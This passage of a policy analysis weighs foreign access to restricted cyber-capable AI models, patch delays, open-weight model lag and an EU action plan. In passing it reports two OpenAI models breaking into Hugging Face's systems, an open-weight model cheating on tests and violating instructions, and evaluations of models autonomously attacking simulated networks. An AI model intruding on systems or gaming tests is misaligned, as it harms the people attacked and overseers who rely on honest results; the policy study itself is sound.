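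Other foreign users have published less. In late 2026 French, German and Polish agencies had access to OpenAI's models, and Ukraine's digital ministry was using Daybreak to protect civilian infrastructure. NATO's central institutions were processing up to 300 billion tokens a month, but that figure measures how much they used the models, not what the models found.

### How much do restricted models add?

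Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has come closest to comparing a restricted and a public model on real code. It found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, the restricted model. Anthropic wrote that this was over ten times as many as Mozilla had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6, which was publicly available.

These were different releases, but browser versions only a few months apart share most of their code. Mozilla had presumably fixed the flaws Opus found, so Mythos Preview was searching code with some of the easier flaws already removed, which makes the 271 more impressive. But Mozilla had more practice the second time, and it may have searched more of the browser, for longer and with better instructions. Anthropic did not report how much effort went into either search. The tenfold difference is probably too large for effort alone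 to explain, but it does not measure the model's advantage.

In a more controlled test, the models had to build working exploits for known flaws in Firefox 147. CERT-EU's *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times in several hundred attempts and Opus 4.6 twice. The security company XBOW called Mythos Preview a "significant step up" on its test of web exploits, and the model came first on two new academic tests of exploit-building, whose development Anthropic had supported.

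The clearest advantage of the restricted model was therefore in building exploits, which is also the skill that makes it dangerous. A maintainer who receives 70 reports a month can use working exploits to decide which ones to read first, but defenders can often repair a flaw without exploiting it. The gap between 181 and two overstates what a bank would lose by using the weaker model to scan its own code, because what matters there is how many flaws each model finds.

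Defenders were already finding many vulnerabilities with publicly available models before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. CERT-EU had built a system of AI agents from such models, with a separate agent for each type of flaw. The agents shared what they learned, tried to exploit the flaws they found and wrote patches for them. CERT-EU reported that the system consistently found real, exploitable vulnerabilities in software that organisations were using, though it did not publish a count. The security company AISLE's automated system discovered all 12 of the vulnerabilities disclosed in January 2026, three months before Glasswing, in OpenSSL, some of the most heavily checked code in the world.

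VulnCheck's count supports this. If Glasswing's 126 published flaws are all among the 1,061 that VulnCheck traced to AI, the programme accounts for about one in eight. Some of the others may have been found with OpenAI's restricted models, and Glasswing partners may have fixed many flaws in their own products without publishing them. Still, people without Mythos probably found a large share of the AI-discovered flaws published in those months.

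Anthropic's experience with its own products is similar. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, which then ran on the publicly available Opus 4.7, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Maintainers had patched 97 of the flaws Mythos had found in its scan of open-source software. Anthropic attributes the difference to companies fixing their own code, while the open-source fixes depended on volunteers. The 2,100 vulnerabilities were reported without severity ratings, so many may have been minor. But the comparison suggests that a defender with a publicly available model and enough engineers to fix what it finds can be better off than one with Mythos and a long backlog of unpatched flaws.

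Anthropic has written that many generally available models can find large numbers of vulnerabilities, though not the most sophisticated ones. In July, ENISA (2026) went further, judging that existing models could produce comparable results in the hands of skilled security experts. This is expert opinion rather than a measured result, but CERT-EU's system is one example.

These comparisons are also becoming outdated. Mozilla's involved Opus 4.6, and Anthropic has since started selling stronger models. Since June, the public Fable models and the restricted Mythos models have differed only in their safeguards, so a defender who asks Fable 5.2 to check code for errors may get much the same answer as a Mythos user. The answers should differ when the defender asks for a working exploit to prove that an error is dangerous.

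A fair test would give both versions the same code, instructions and budget, and have reviewers judge the findings without knowing which model produced them. It would count the confirmed flaws that only the restricted version found. None of the comparisons above meets these conditions. Mozilla's result and the exploit tests make it likely that Mythos Preview gave its first users a real advantage over the public models available in April. It is much less certain how much of that advantage Mythos 5.2 still has over Fable 5.2 for ordinary defensive work.

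The value of access may differ between defenders. If ENISA is right that experts can make up for a weaker model, a large bank with its own security researchers loses less by waiting for access than a small country's hospital network does. But CERT Polska's researchers spent most of their effort on work the models could not do, and a hospital network without such researchers would struggle to use Mythos well. It would probably benefit more from a shared national team that has access and can check the findings and help with repairs than from its own account.

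## Are defenders without access protected by the work of those who have it?

A hospital in Lisbon uses an operating system, browser and database written by a small number of companies and volunteer projects, and every hospital with the same versions has the same flaws. If Microsoft finds a flaw with Mythos and fixes it, the Lisbon hospital gets the fix with its next update, even if nobody there has heard of Project Glasswing. On this view, giving scarce access to thousands of hospitals would be wasteful, because they would find the same flaws and report them to the same few maintainers. Anthropic relied on this reasoning in June when it estimated how many people an attack on each partner could affect, and when it wrote that most of the new partners provide critical infrastructure to many countries besides their own.

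The argument is strongest for widely used code, wherever its maintainers live. In the Eclipse Foundation's *Frontier AI and the next phase of software vulnerability defence* (2026), Mike Milinkovich wrote that the foundation, an open-source organisation with its legal seat in the EU, had taken part in Glasswing from the start through a partnership with Alpha-Omega. In May the foundation believed it was the only EU-based participant. Its repairs reach both American and European users.

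### From discovery to installation

A defender abroad is safer only after a long process that ends with installing a patch. First, someone finds a flaw and reports it privately to the software's maintainers, who confirm it, then write and test a patch. The maintainers may give large distributors time to prepare before publishing the patch and a warning. Each organisation that uses the software then has to notice the warning, work out which of its machines are affected, and install the patch.

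In August 2026, the security firm Calif and OpenAI independently reported two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind most of the world's websites, on the same day, according to Geo News' *Websites go dark worldwide as AI exposes critical security flaws* (2026). The Free Press Journal's *PHP Security Vulnerabilities Explained* reports that Calif belonged to Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme that gave it AI tools for finding and fixing flaws in web software.

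One of the flaws was in how PHP handles running out of memory. It jumps to another part of the program and leaves behind half-built data, which the clean-up code then treats as complete. An attacker who sends a carefully built request can use that data to run programs on the server without a password.

PHP's developers kept two critical flaws secret for about two months and gave Linux distributors the patches in advance. Details leaked on 20 October, and the developers published the fix the next day, as planned. The Netherlands took its digital identity system offline as a precaution, and France and Finland shut down public websites, according to MercoPress' *Global alert over two critical PHP flaws forces government websites offline* (2026). These governments didn't have to find the flaws themselves to get the fix, which is how indirect protection is supposed to work.

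### What other people's patches do not reach

Other defenders' work does less to protect a bank's own loan system, because no outsider has the code. Outsiders can buy a records program sold only to hospitals in one region, but they have little reason to examine it. Patches to the components inside such software help only partly. If the bank's program doesn't check who is asking for a customer's file, a fully patched database will still return it. CERT-EU therefore advises organisations to scan the code they develop themselves before attackers do.

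Old software is also less well protected. According to IT-Administrator's *PHP2Shell*, about 24 million of the internet services that reveal their PHP version use 8.1 or older, for which the project published no finished update. For three of these old versions, the developers released source code fixes that administrators have to apply themselves, and some Linux distributors supply their own fixes. Five days after the release, only about 8.8 million of the 32.4 million services still listed as vulnerable could have been fixed by installing a finished version.

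Industrial equipment often stays in use even longer. In October, attackers took over refrigeration controllers in hundreds of French shops and spoiled the food, and on 2 November they did the same in several other European countries. The manufacturer, Danfoss, said most of the affected systems were older products that no longer received updates, according to The Korea Times' *European supermarket fridges got hacked. Again. Here's what to know* (2026). A Belgian installer said a thorough repair required physical changes to the units as well as new software, according to Help Net Security's *Second wave of refrigeration cyberattacks hits European supermarkets* (2026). The security company Forescout had found almost 13,000 refrigeration services exposed to the internet in 99 countries, according to ITPro's *A freezer should never accept an instruction to heat to 50°C*.

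A shop's security also depends on how it sets up its equipment, because a vendor's patch doesn't change the shop's password or take its freezer off the internet. The head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said that the French fridges had been connected directly to the internet with default passwords. In Sweden, all 23 affected ICA stores had connected their equipment outside the chain's central network, according to TechCentral.ie's *European authorities probe ongoing attacks targeting grocery refrigerators*.

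Investigators have not published exactly how the attackers got in, and British officials and outside experts saw no sign that they used AI. The case shows how little some defenders gain from other people's patches, but it is weak evidence for giving those defenders Mythos. The weaknesses that officials described were already known, and to fix them the shops needed new controllers and someone to disconnect the old ones.

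### The patch gap

The patch gap is the time between the publication of a patch and its installation. During this time, attackers can work out the flaw from the patch, and an AI model can help them build an exploit. When someone else finds a flaw and a patch is published, an organisation that updates slowly can therefore be worse off until it installs the patch, because anyone can now look up a flaw that perhaps nobody knew about before.

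Whether the organisation is worse off depends on when attackers would have found the flaw by themselves. If they would have found it within a month, publication brought the danger forward only slightly, and the organisation at least has a patch to install. If they would have taken ten years, the discovery has only harmed the owner of a machine that will never receive the patch. The PHP flaws had escaped notice for more than a decade, which suggests that attackers would have taken a long time to find them. But Amazon's decoy servers recorded an attempt to exploit them on 17 October, four days before the patch, and Amazon doesn't know how the attacker had learned of them. Either information about the flaws had leaked or someone else had found them too.

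CERT-EU cites a Google estimate that the mean time from a vulnerability's disclosure to its exploitation fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus seven days, meaning that attackers used the flaw, on average, a week before the patch existed. The mean includes only flaws that attackers used, and a few that they used secretly for months can pull it below zero, so the typical patch does not necessarily come a week too late. Still, companies usually take 30 to 60 days to install patches, which would have been roughly fast enough in 2018 but is much too slow if attackers need only days.

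The same estimate also weakens the complaint that patches help attackers by revealing flaws. When attackers use a flaw before its patch is out, they can't have learned of it from the patch, and earlier discovery by defenders would have helped even organisations that are slow to patch. Publication is most dangerous for flaws that attackers had not found, and a very capable model is most likely to add flaws of this kind.

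So far the PHP flaws have done less damage than many people feared. About two weeks after the patch, roughly 29 million of the 46 million servers whose PHP version was known were still vulnerable, but researchers had seen no mass break-ins, according to @IT's *PHPの重大欠陥「PHP2Shell」 4600万台中2900万台がいまだに脆弱* (2026). Attackers have to adapt the exploit to each server's version, memory settings and applications.

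Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October's critical CVEs, two weeks on* reports that attackers exploited a flaw in PHP, which runs the firewalls' management pages, on at least 24 Palo Alto Networks firewalls in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. Palo Alto Networks was one of the first Glasswing partners, but its early access to Mythos did not protect these customers from a flaw in a component that other people maintain.

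Some indirect protection can arrive before a patch does. Cloudflare was updating its filters to block attacks on its customers' sites before the PHP fix was out, according to *European governments shut down online services as hackers exploit critical PHP vulnerabilities* (2026). CERT-EU notes that shared services like this can start blocking attacks within hours. Cloudflare's technology chief called the filters only a stopgap, and they don't protect machines whose traffic doesn't pass through them.

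### How long do defenders take?

In an ENISA survey, 45% of EU companies that manage IT services for other organisations needed over three months to install critical patches on critical systems, according to Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy* (2026). One slow provider can therefore leave several hospitals or town halls exposed. The survey also found that 43% of these providers had not assessed their own security in a full year. ENISA separately scores EU countries on their cybersecurity policy and practice, and the average was 71.53 out of 100. A government can have good rules even if the company that runs its servers takes months to install patches.

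Delays vary a good deal between sectors. Skritaite, Philippou and Komzaite-Kraujale (2026), in *ENISA NIS360*, found that most banks detect vulnerabilities almost immediately. Many of the institutions that banks use for trading and settlement are slower to patch critical flaws, because of old systems or tight budgets. More than half of the health organisations surveyed track only some of their equipment. A hospital with incomplete records may not know that it runs PHP, which can be part of a product bought for another purpose.

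Staff shortages explain part of the delay. In an earlier ENISA survey of 1,080 organisations, three in four could not attract the specialists they needed, and patching could take months as a result, according to LB.ua's *Європа не може знайти фахівців для захисту критичної інфраструктури* (2025).

Slow patching seems to be about as common in the United States as elsewhere. Figures from the scanning company Censys, reported in Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026), imply that about 24% of identifiable PHP services in the United States had the fix after nearly a week, compared with about 26% worldwide. These numbers are rough because most PHP services hide their version, some distributors repair the software without changing the version number, and a server in the United States may belong to a foreign company. Still, they provide no evidence that being in the same country as the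 leading AI developers leads organizations to update faster.

The people who write the patches are also short of time. PHP's foundation has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026). The team had known about the underlying problem for two years, but did not see it as urgent at first and then debated how to fix it without breaking other people's extensions. Recognising the danger and making time for the repair delayed the fix more than finding the problem did.

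AI is adding to this work, as the maintainers of OpenSSL and curl have found. One company told ENISA that it went from about 80 published vulnerabilities in the first quarter of 2025 to almost 500 in the first quarter of 2026, and then to about 500 a day once it used frontier AI tools. This is one unnamed company's account, but a team used to 80 a quarter could not repair 500 a day. In April HackerOne, which runs reward schemes for people who report flaws, stopped accepting submissions to its programme for open-source software because maintainers could not keep up.

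### The example of a bank

A hypothetical bank without access to any restricted model shows how these limits combine. The numbers are invented. Products from global vendors make up 60% of the bank's code, open source makes up 25%, and the bank wrote the other 15% itself. The code contains 100 serious flaws, spread evenly. The vendors and open-source maintainers have access, find 80% of the flaws in their code, and patch every one they find. Nobody scans the code the bank wrote.

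| Part of the bank's code | Serious flaws (invented) | Found and patched by others | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global vendor products, 60% | 60 | 48 | 12 |
| Open source, 25% | 25 | 20 | 5 |
| The bank's own code, 15% | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 100 | 68 | 32 |

Just by installing updates, the bank has removed about two thirds of its flaws. This large benefit is the reason for starting with vendors. But 15% of the code remains unexamined, and it now contains almost half of the remaining flaws. If the bank got access and also found 80% of the flaws in its own code, it could remove 12 more, leaving 20.

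The table assumes that the bank installs each patch immediately. A slower bank may still have flaws open when attackers have a working exploit for them. If the 68 patches arrive evenly over a year and attackers need ten days to turn each one into an exploit, the number of such flaws on a typical day is the number of patches per day (68 ÷ 365) multiplied by the number of days beyond ten that the bank takes to install each patch.

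| Time the bank takes to install a patch | Days open to a working exploit | Such flaws on a typical day |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 0 | 0 |
| 30 days | 20 | About 4 |
| 90 days | 80 | About 15 |

If the bank takes 90 days to install patches, it always has about 15 flaws that attackers know how to use. Many of the providers in ENISA's survey take longer. The bank had more flaws before the scanning began, but attackers may not have known about any of them. Installing patches within five days would probably help this bank more at first than access to Mythos would. In this example, a bank that already installs patches in five days gains nothing from going faster, and its own code is the obvious next place to look for flaws.

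The result depends heavily on the invented numbers. Attackers don't build an exploit for every patch, and if they built one for every ten patches, the 15 would fall to between one and two. Flaws in the bank's own code are also harder to find, because attackers can't download the code and usually have to probe the running system from outside. But fewer people have checked that code, so it may have a disproportionate number of flaws. The example also leaves out default passwords and unsupported machines.

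### Should repair come before access?

One reply to foreign demands for access is that organisations which take three months to install a patch need staff, test systems and newer equipment rather than a longer list of flaws, and that governments should pay for those first. Anthropic wrote in June that the bottleneck was now verifying, disclosing and patching flaws, and that it would gradually shift its support towards that work. After a month with Mythos, the Eclipse Foundation similarly concluded that procedures, checks and human oversight mattered at least as much as the model, and that researchers could reuse the methods with cheaper models that anyone can buy.

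The reply is right for many defenders. Installing patches faster protects them against every flaw that has a patch, whoever found it, while a scan helps only with the flaws it finds. The supermarkets would have gained far more from new controllers than from any model.

The case for funding repairs is less persuasive as a reason to refuse access. Money for repairs does nothing about flaws that nobody has found, such as the 15 in the bank's own code. Repair and access are also hard to separate, because Glasswing partners use Mythos to write patches as well as to find flaws. The PHP Foundation's *One Month of Ecosystem Security Engineering* (2026) describes spending a security grant from Alpha-Omega on a volunteer team and on scanning PHP projects with AI models. The team also offers to handle floods of poor AI-generated reports for maintainers, according to the foundation's *A guide for PHP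 project maintainers* (2026). Paying maintainers speeds up the writing of patches, but the foundation cannot install them on other people's servers, so users still have to do that themselves.

Putting repair strictly first could also delay access for a very long time. If three in four organisations can't find the specialists they want, a larger budget will not produce them within a year, and replacing industrial equipment takes even longer. A bank that can already repair what it finds would have to wait for other organisations to improve, even though their improvements would have no bearing on its own code.

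Judging by the PHP figures, slow patching is also as common in the United States as elsewhere, so it can't justify a preference for American organisations. It could justify requiring every applicant to show, for example, that it installs critical patches within two weeks and has people to deal with new findings. Some foreign banks would pass this test, while some American organisations would not. For organisations that fail, public money is probably better spent on replacing unsupported systems and paying a provider that patches quickly.

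## How long does a head start last, and what can excluded countries use instead?

A foreign bank that receives a restricted model five months late loses little if attackers need two years to get something comparable, but it loses its whole head start if they need only four months. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, ENISA and UK AISI each published a figure for how long attackers would need. The figures differ partly because they measure different things.

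### Two forecasts and a measurement

On 2 June Anthropic wrote that it expected many other AI companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, and that those companies could release them without safeguards. The forecast covers both closed and open-weight models. The first partners had already had Mythos Preview for eight weeks by then, so the forecast implies a head start of roughly 8 to 14 months from the April launch.

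ENISA wrote in July that open-weight models might reach a similar level within 9 to 12 months, but did not explain how it arrived at this range. It began drafting the paper in early May, so the estimate may have been two months old when it was published.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, also from July, compared two Chinese open-weight models with older closed models on 70 short security tasks. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The institute also had the models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On this task, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

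From these results UK AISI concluded that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was more than seven months behind on the simulated network, where it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that was itself below the frontier. UK AISI gives the network results less weight because it has only a few such networks. CAISI, as the US Commerce Department's testing centre was then called, also judged GLM-5.2's cyber abilities similar to those of Opus 4.6.

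UK AISI warned that its result was not a prediction of whether open-weight models would repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Even if open-weight models' lag had been steady while progress was gradual, it could have grown much longer after a jump.

### What had arrived by December 2026

The next Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, appeared in July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* found that it performed significantly below the newest closed models. It beat GLM-5.2, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, but it was not a Mythos-class model.

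Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company considered the model so good at exploiting flaws that it decided to hold back the weights for two weeks and let only selected security partners use it. If Z.ai kept to that schedule, anyone could download the model from about 28 August. A month later, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) said that models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived".

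Their evidence includes ExploitBench, a test built on known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). A difference of six could easily be chance, and the test covers only one kind of task in one browser. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) places GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier on an index of cyber ability from the research group Epoch AI. Six to seven months before August is January or February, before Mythos Preview existed.

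Both forecasts look too slow on either result. The exploit test suggests that a comparable open-weight model was available less than five months after Mythos Preview launched. Epoch AI's lag, if it stayed constant, would put one in October or November. ENISA's range, counted from July, begins in April 2027.

Anthropic's forecast is harder to judge because it did not say how many companies count as "many", and its range began only on 2 December. OpenAI had a comparable model before Anthropic made the forecast. A similar model without effective safeguards, which was the development Anthropic feared most, came about three months after its warning instead of at least six. UK AISI's measured lag was the best guide, despite the institute's caution about using it that way.

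Open-weight models have kept up since then. *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*, from the-geek.ru, describes a test by the company Vals on simulated corporate networks. An open-weight DeepSeek model completed 73% of the tasks on average, and OpenAI's most advanced restricted security model completed 81%.

The end of the head start did not bring an immediate disaster. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisited his earlier argument that little had visibly changed a month after the GLM-5.3 weights came out, and that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos itself had leaked in April. By 30 October, after the PHP flaws and other critical disclosures, he largely stood by this but admitted he was nervous about it. If he is right, losing a day of the head start harms defenders less than the Glasswing announcement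 implied. But two quiet months are weak evidence, because attackers need time to adopt a new tool, and the calm may be partly because Glasswing partners had already patched the most dangerous flaws.

### The cost of 156 days

Anthropic launched Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The European Commission confirmed ENISA's access to Mythos 5 on 10 September, 156 days later. The table compares this delay with each estimate of the window, the time from launch until others have a comparable model.

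| Basis | End of the window | Length from 7 April | Share used up by 156 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 6 to 12 months from 2 June | 2 December 2026 to 2 June 2027 | 239 to 421 days | 65% to 37% |
| ENISA, 9 to 12 months from 1 July | 1 April to 1 July 2027 | 359 to 450 days | 43% to 35% |
| UK AISI, lag of 4 to 7 months | 7 August to 7 November 2026 | 122 to 214 days | All of it, or 73% |
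| GLM-5.3 weights, if published on 28 August | 28 August 2026 | 143 days | All of it |

On the last basis, ENISA's access came 13 days after attackers could download a comparable model.

The calculation assumes that the head start began at launch and that attackers could use an open-weight model as soon as it appeared. It also counts access from the day of the Commission's statement, though access may have begun slightly earlier. More importantly, it leaves out other suppliers. The EU received OpenAI's tools in July, so European agencies went without any restricted American model for three to four months rather than five. In September ENISA got Mythos 5, which is newer than the model that GLM-5.3 matched, so ENISA may still have been ahead of attackers in some respects.

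A fixed delay does more harm when the window is short. If the window had lasted 421 days, ENISA would have had 265 days to use the model before attackers had one like it, compared with 58 days if the window had lasted 214. Since companies usually take 30 to 60 days to install a patch, many flaws found in those 58 days would still have been unpatched when the window closed.

A short head start also limits how long exclusion lasts. Once an open-weight model matches the restricted one, an excluded agency can download it as soon as attackers can, so the agency loses the chance to get ahead of them but need not fall behind.

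The delay recurs with each new model. Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June, 63 days after the preview; Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, 84 days later; and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, 69 days after that. A country that needed 156 days to negotiate access to each model would always be at least one version behind, as ENISA was in September. Each version also creates a new head start in whatever it can do that older models can't. If the lag reported by UK AISI holds, an open-weight model will match Mythos 5.2 between March and June 2027. An agreement that covers future versions is therefore worth much more than access to a single model, because the negotiation delays access only once.

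### Public models and rival programmes

The easiest substitute is a model on general sale. Fable 5.2 can read a hospital's code and suggest repairs, and Anthropic offers the tools it built to help Glasswing partners find flaws faster to trusted security teams on request. Customers pay the ordinary price per token. A large bank can afford that, but ENISA sees a risk that small European manufacturers will go without such testing because of the cost. The developer also decides what the model refuses, and in June the US government's order led Anthropic to switch off the public model as well.

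Refusals can be most harmful in an emergency. In July, two of OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models for others. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with American frontier models, it ran into their guardrails and used GLM-5.2 instead, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). Hugging Face had this problem even though it is based in the developers' home country.

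Excluded countries can avoid many of these refusals by using a rival developer's programme. OpenAI supplied nine British banks while Anthropic could not, and CERT Polska used OpenAI's models to examine MikroTik's routers. In the Vals test, an attack run with OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol cost $17 to $46, much less than an expert's time would cost. However, a second American supplier does not protect these countries against a new export order.

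### Open-weight models on one's own machines

An open-weight model on a defender's own machines avoids the main drawbacks of hosted access, because nobody else can switch it off and nobody else sees the code it examines.

These models are now good enough for serious security work. The security company Graphistry called GLM-5.2 the first open-weight model it would recommend for a "frontier-like" cybersecurity experience, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai claims that its models have found more than 2,400 flaws, including some in the Linux kernel, and that over 1,000 are of high or critical severity. That count is weak evidence of how the models compare with Mythos on the same code.

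An open-weight model can also do work that the public American models refuse. Anthropic's researchers gave GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller version, public information about two known flaws, one in Chrome, and the model combined the flaws into a working exploit. According to Kumari, this took eight hours of computing and 20 minutes of human attention, and cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. A defender can use such an exploit to show a reluctant manager that a repair is urgent.

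Using these models is cheap. At advertised prices, one of UK AISI's long network attacks cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These prices are for hosted use, and a defender who sends code to the developer's own service gives up the privacy of running the model locally. Running it locally requires suitable hardware. GLM-5.3 Flash has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, so its weights take up 320 gigabytes even at one byte each. A bank or a national agency can buy or rent servers for that and pay someone to maintain them, but a village water company would need an agency to run the model for it.

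Open weights also let governments evaluate models without asking anyone's permission. Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own tests of GLM-5.3 on 30 October and found the model more than twice as capable of building exploits as its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). That autumn, Britain had to settle with Washington whether UK AISI could test American models before their release.

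Trust is a bigger obstacle than price. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Irregular found that the model cheated in some tests and violated instructions. A user can isolate the model from the internet so that it can't send code anywhere, but the user still can't tell whether it has overlooked a flaw or invented one. People have to check its findings, as CERT Polska's researchers did with OpenAI's models.

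Future supply is also uncertain, because Z.ai and DeepSeek may stop publishing weights, or the Chinese government may stop them. Graphistry suspected that Z.ai had illegally distilled GLM-5.2 from the answers of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. The claim is unproven, and Z.ai did not respond to Axios. If it is true, excluded countries depend indirectly on American models even when they use Chinese ones, and better protection against copying would lengthen their wait.

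American companies also publish some model weights. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* mentions Antares, a family of open-weight models from Cisco that search code for vulnerabilities. A ministry barred from using Chinese software could run these, though they do not replace a general model that can also investigate an attack or test a repair.

### Is dependence itself the problem?

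Some Europeans think better access is the wrong goal because it would deepen their dependence on foreign models. A security team that gets Mythos will build its routines around it, and the better the model works, the more a sudden withdrawal will hurt. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that without its own computing power, models and data, Europe will remain "a vulnerable user of frontier AI systems made elsewhere". The Commission wants European organisations to adopt such tools without creating new strategic dependencies.

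The June order shows that the worry about dependence is realistic. But a defender that loses Mythos keeps the repairs it made with the model. If it also kept its own staff and the ability to switch to another model, it is still safer than a defender that refused Mythos on principle. The danger of dependence is therefore a reason to prepare for losing access, but only a weak reason to refuse it.

It is also unclear how independent a European model would be. It would probably run on American-designed chips, and a small EU country would depend on a company in Paris instead of one in San Francisco. That may well be an improvement, since the country has a vote in the EU but not in the United States. For Kenya or Peru, a French model is as foreign as an American one. Neither country could afford to build its own, so open weights offer them the most control they can realistically get.

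The Hugging Face case suggests that full independence is rare even for the leading countries. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) describes an American model out of control, an American victim and a Chinese model that helped with the defence. A country that lacks full independence may do better to hold something the others need. ENISA suggests that Europe's incident reports, malware samples and other security data could train trusted European models and give Europe leverage in procurement negotiations. The data would need strong safeguards, because a collection of Europe's security failures would also be valuable to an attacker.

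### What the EU's Action Plan offers

The Commission published its Action Plan on 7 July 2026, a week after the US government withdrew its export order. The plan's main proposal on access is a Blueprint, due in the last quarter of 2026. It would set criteria for European authorities, infrastructure operators, security companies and researchers who want access to restricted models, including security requirements to prevent undue risk. It would also describe what the EU should do if a developer or a foreign government withdraws a model.

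The Blueprint is guidance and places no new obligations on developers, so Anthropic could still refuse applicants who meet the criteria. But clear criteria would help a developer that wants to admit Europeans and can't judge hundreds of unfamiliar applicants. The Commission will also explore joint procurement, in which several governments buy access together. This might help small countries more than the criteria would, because a developer has more reason to negotiate with 27 governments than with Estonia alone.

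A secure testing platform is due in the same quarter. ENISA and the Commission's Joint Research Centre would run it, and hospitals or power companies could use it to try AI models on simulated copies of their systems. Participants must bring their own access to a model and pay their own costs. An organisation without access to Mythos therefore couldn't test it there, but could test open-weight or public models.

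The Commission plans to support a European centre of expertise in 2027 that would test models' dangers and safeguards, including in cybersecurity. Most leading organisations that test models before release are outside the EU. The Commission can already demand access to models for evaluation under the AI Act, but it needs people who know how to evaluate them.

The plan's funding is modest. About €200 million from existing research and digital programmes supports European AI security technology until the EU's current budget period ends in 2027. A further €100 million is for defence start-ups, some of which may work on cyber and AI. The Commission says that European frontier models would require hundreds of billions of euros, which public budgets can only partly cover. Even if the total were only €200 billion, the plan's combined funding of about €300 million would be 0.15% of it, though neither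 sum was meant to pay for a frontier model. The Commission has proposed a new fund to attract private investors and has given computing time to EUROPA, a consortium that is to build an open-source model in all 24 EU languages.

### Will it arrive too late?

For the models of 2026, the head start will end before the evaluation centre or a European frontier model is ready. By 1 October 2026, 177 days after the launch of Mythos Preview, GLM-5.3 had probably been public for a month. The evaluation centre will not exist before 2027, and a European frontier model will take even longer.

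The reply is that there will be more head starts. Anthropic released four Mythos models in seven months, and an access procedure written for one can be reused for the next. Britain's testing institute already existed before anyone needed it for Mythos. By this reasoning, the Blueprint and the evaluation centre are worth having even if they come too late for several models, and both cost far less than hundreds of billions.

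The reply is less convincing for a European frontier model. Its developers would have to catch up with companies that keep improving their own models, and raise similar sums again for each new generation. If they ended up six months behind, their model might find no more flaws than a free Chinese one. Europe would be paying for control and for a model it had reason to trust. That may be worth a great deal in defence, or to a government that expects China to stop publishing weights, but faster bug-finding alone can't justify the price.

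Another action in the plan could bring some of that control much sooner. The Commission wants to let defenders adapt and run existing advanced models at European public computing centres. An agency could run GLM-5.3 there, or a European model such as Mistral's, and neither Washington nor Beijing could switch it off. The agency would still have to wait for someone to publish a better model. The plan gives no date for this action, although the models are already available and many small defenders lack only the machines and staff to run them.

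## Does wider access before general release make leaks and misuse more likely?

A restricted model is most valuable to attackers before they can download a comparable one, which is also when foreign defenders want it most. Each organisation that receives the model has employees, computers and suppliers through which it could reach attackers. The harm from a leak would depend on what the model lets an attacker do.

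### What an attacker would gain

UK AISI studies this with cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into without human help. In April 2026 it tested Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a company network that it later used to test the Chinese open-weight models. The model starts with a connection to the network and must move from machine to machine until it controls all of them. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later finished in 2 of 10 attempts.

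The network was an easy target because its builders had planted a route through it, nobody was defending it, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had a way in, but the institute could not say how the model would do against a well-defended one. Neither model completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system. Both got stuck on the ordinary computers they had to get through to reach the control system, so the result is little evidence of how well they can attack industrial equipment.

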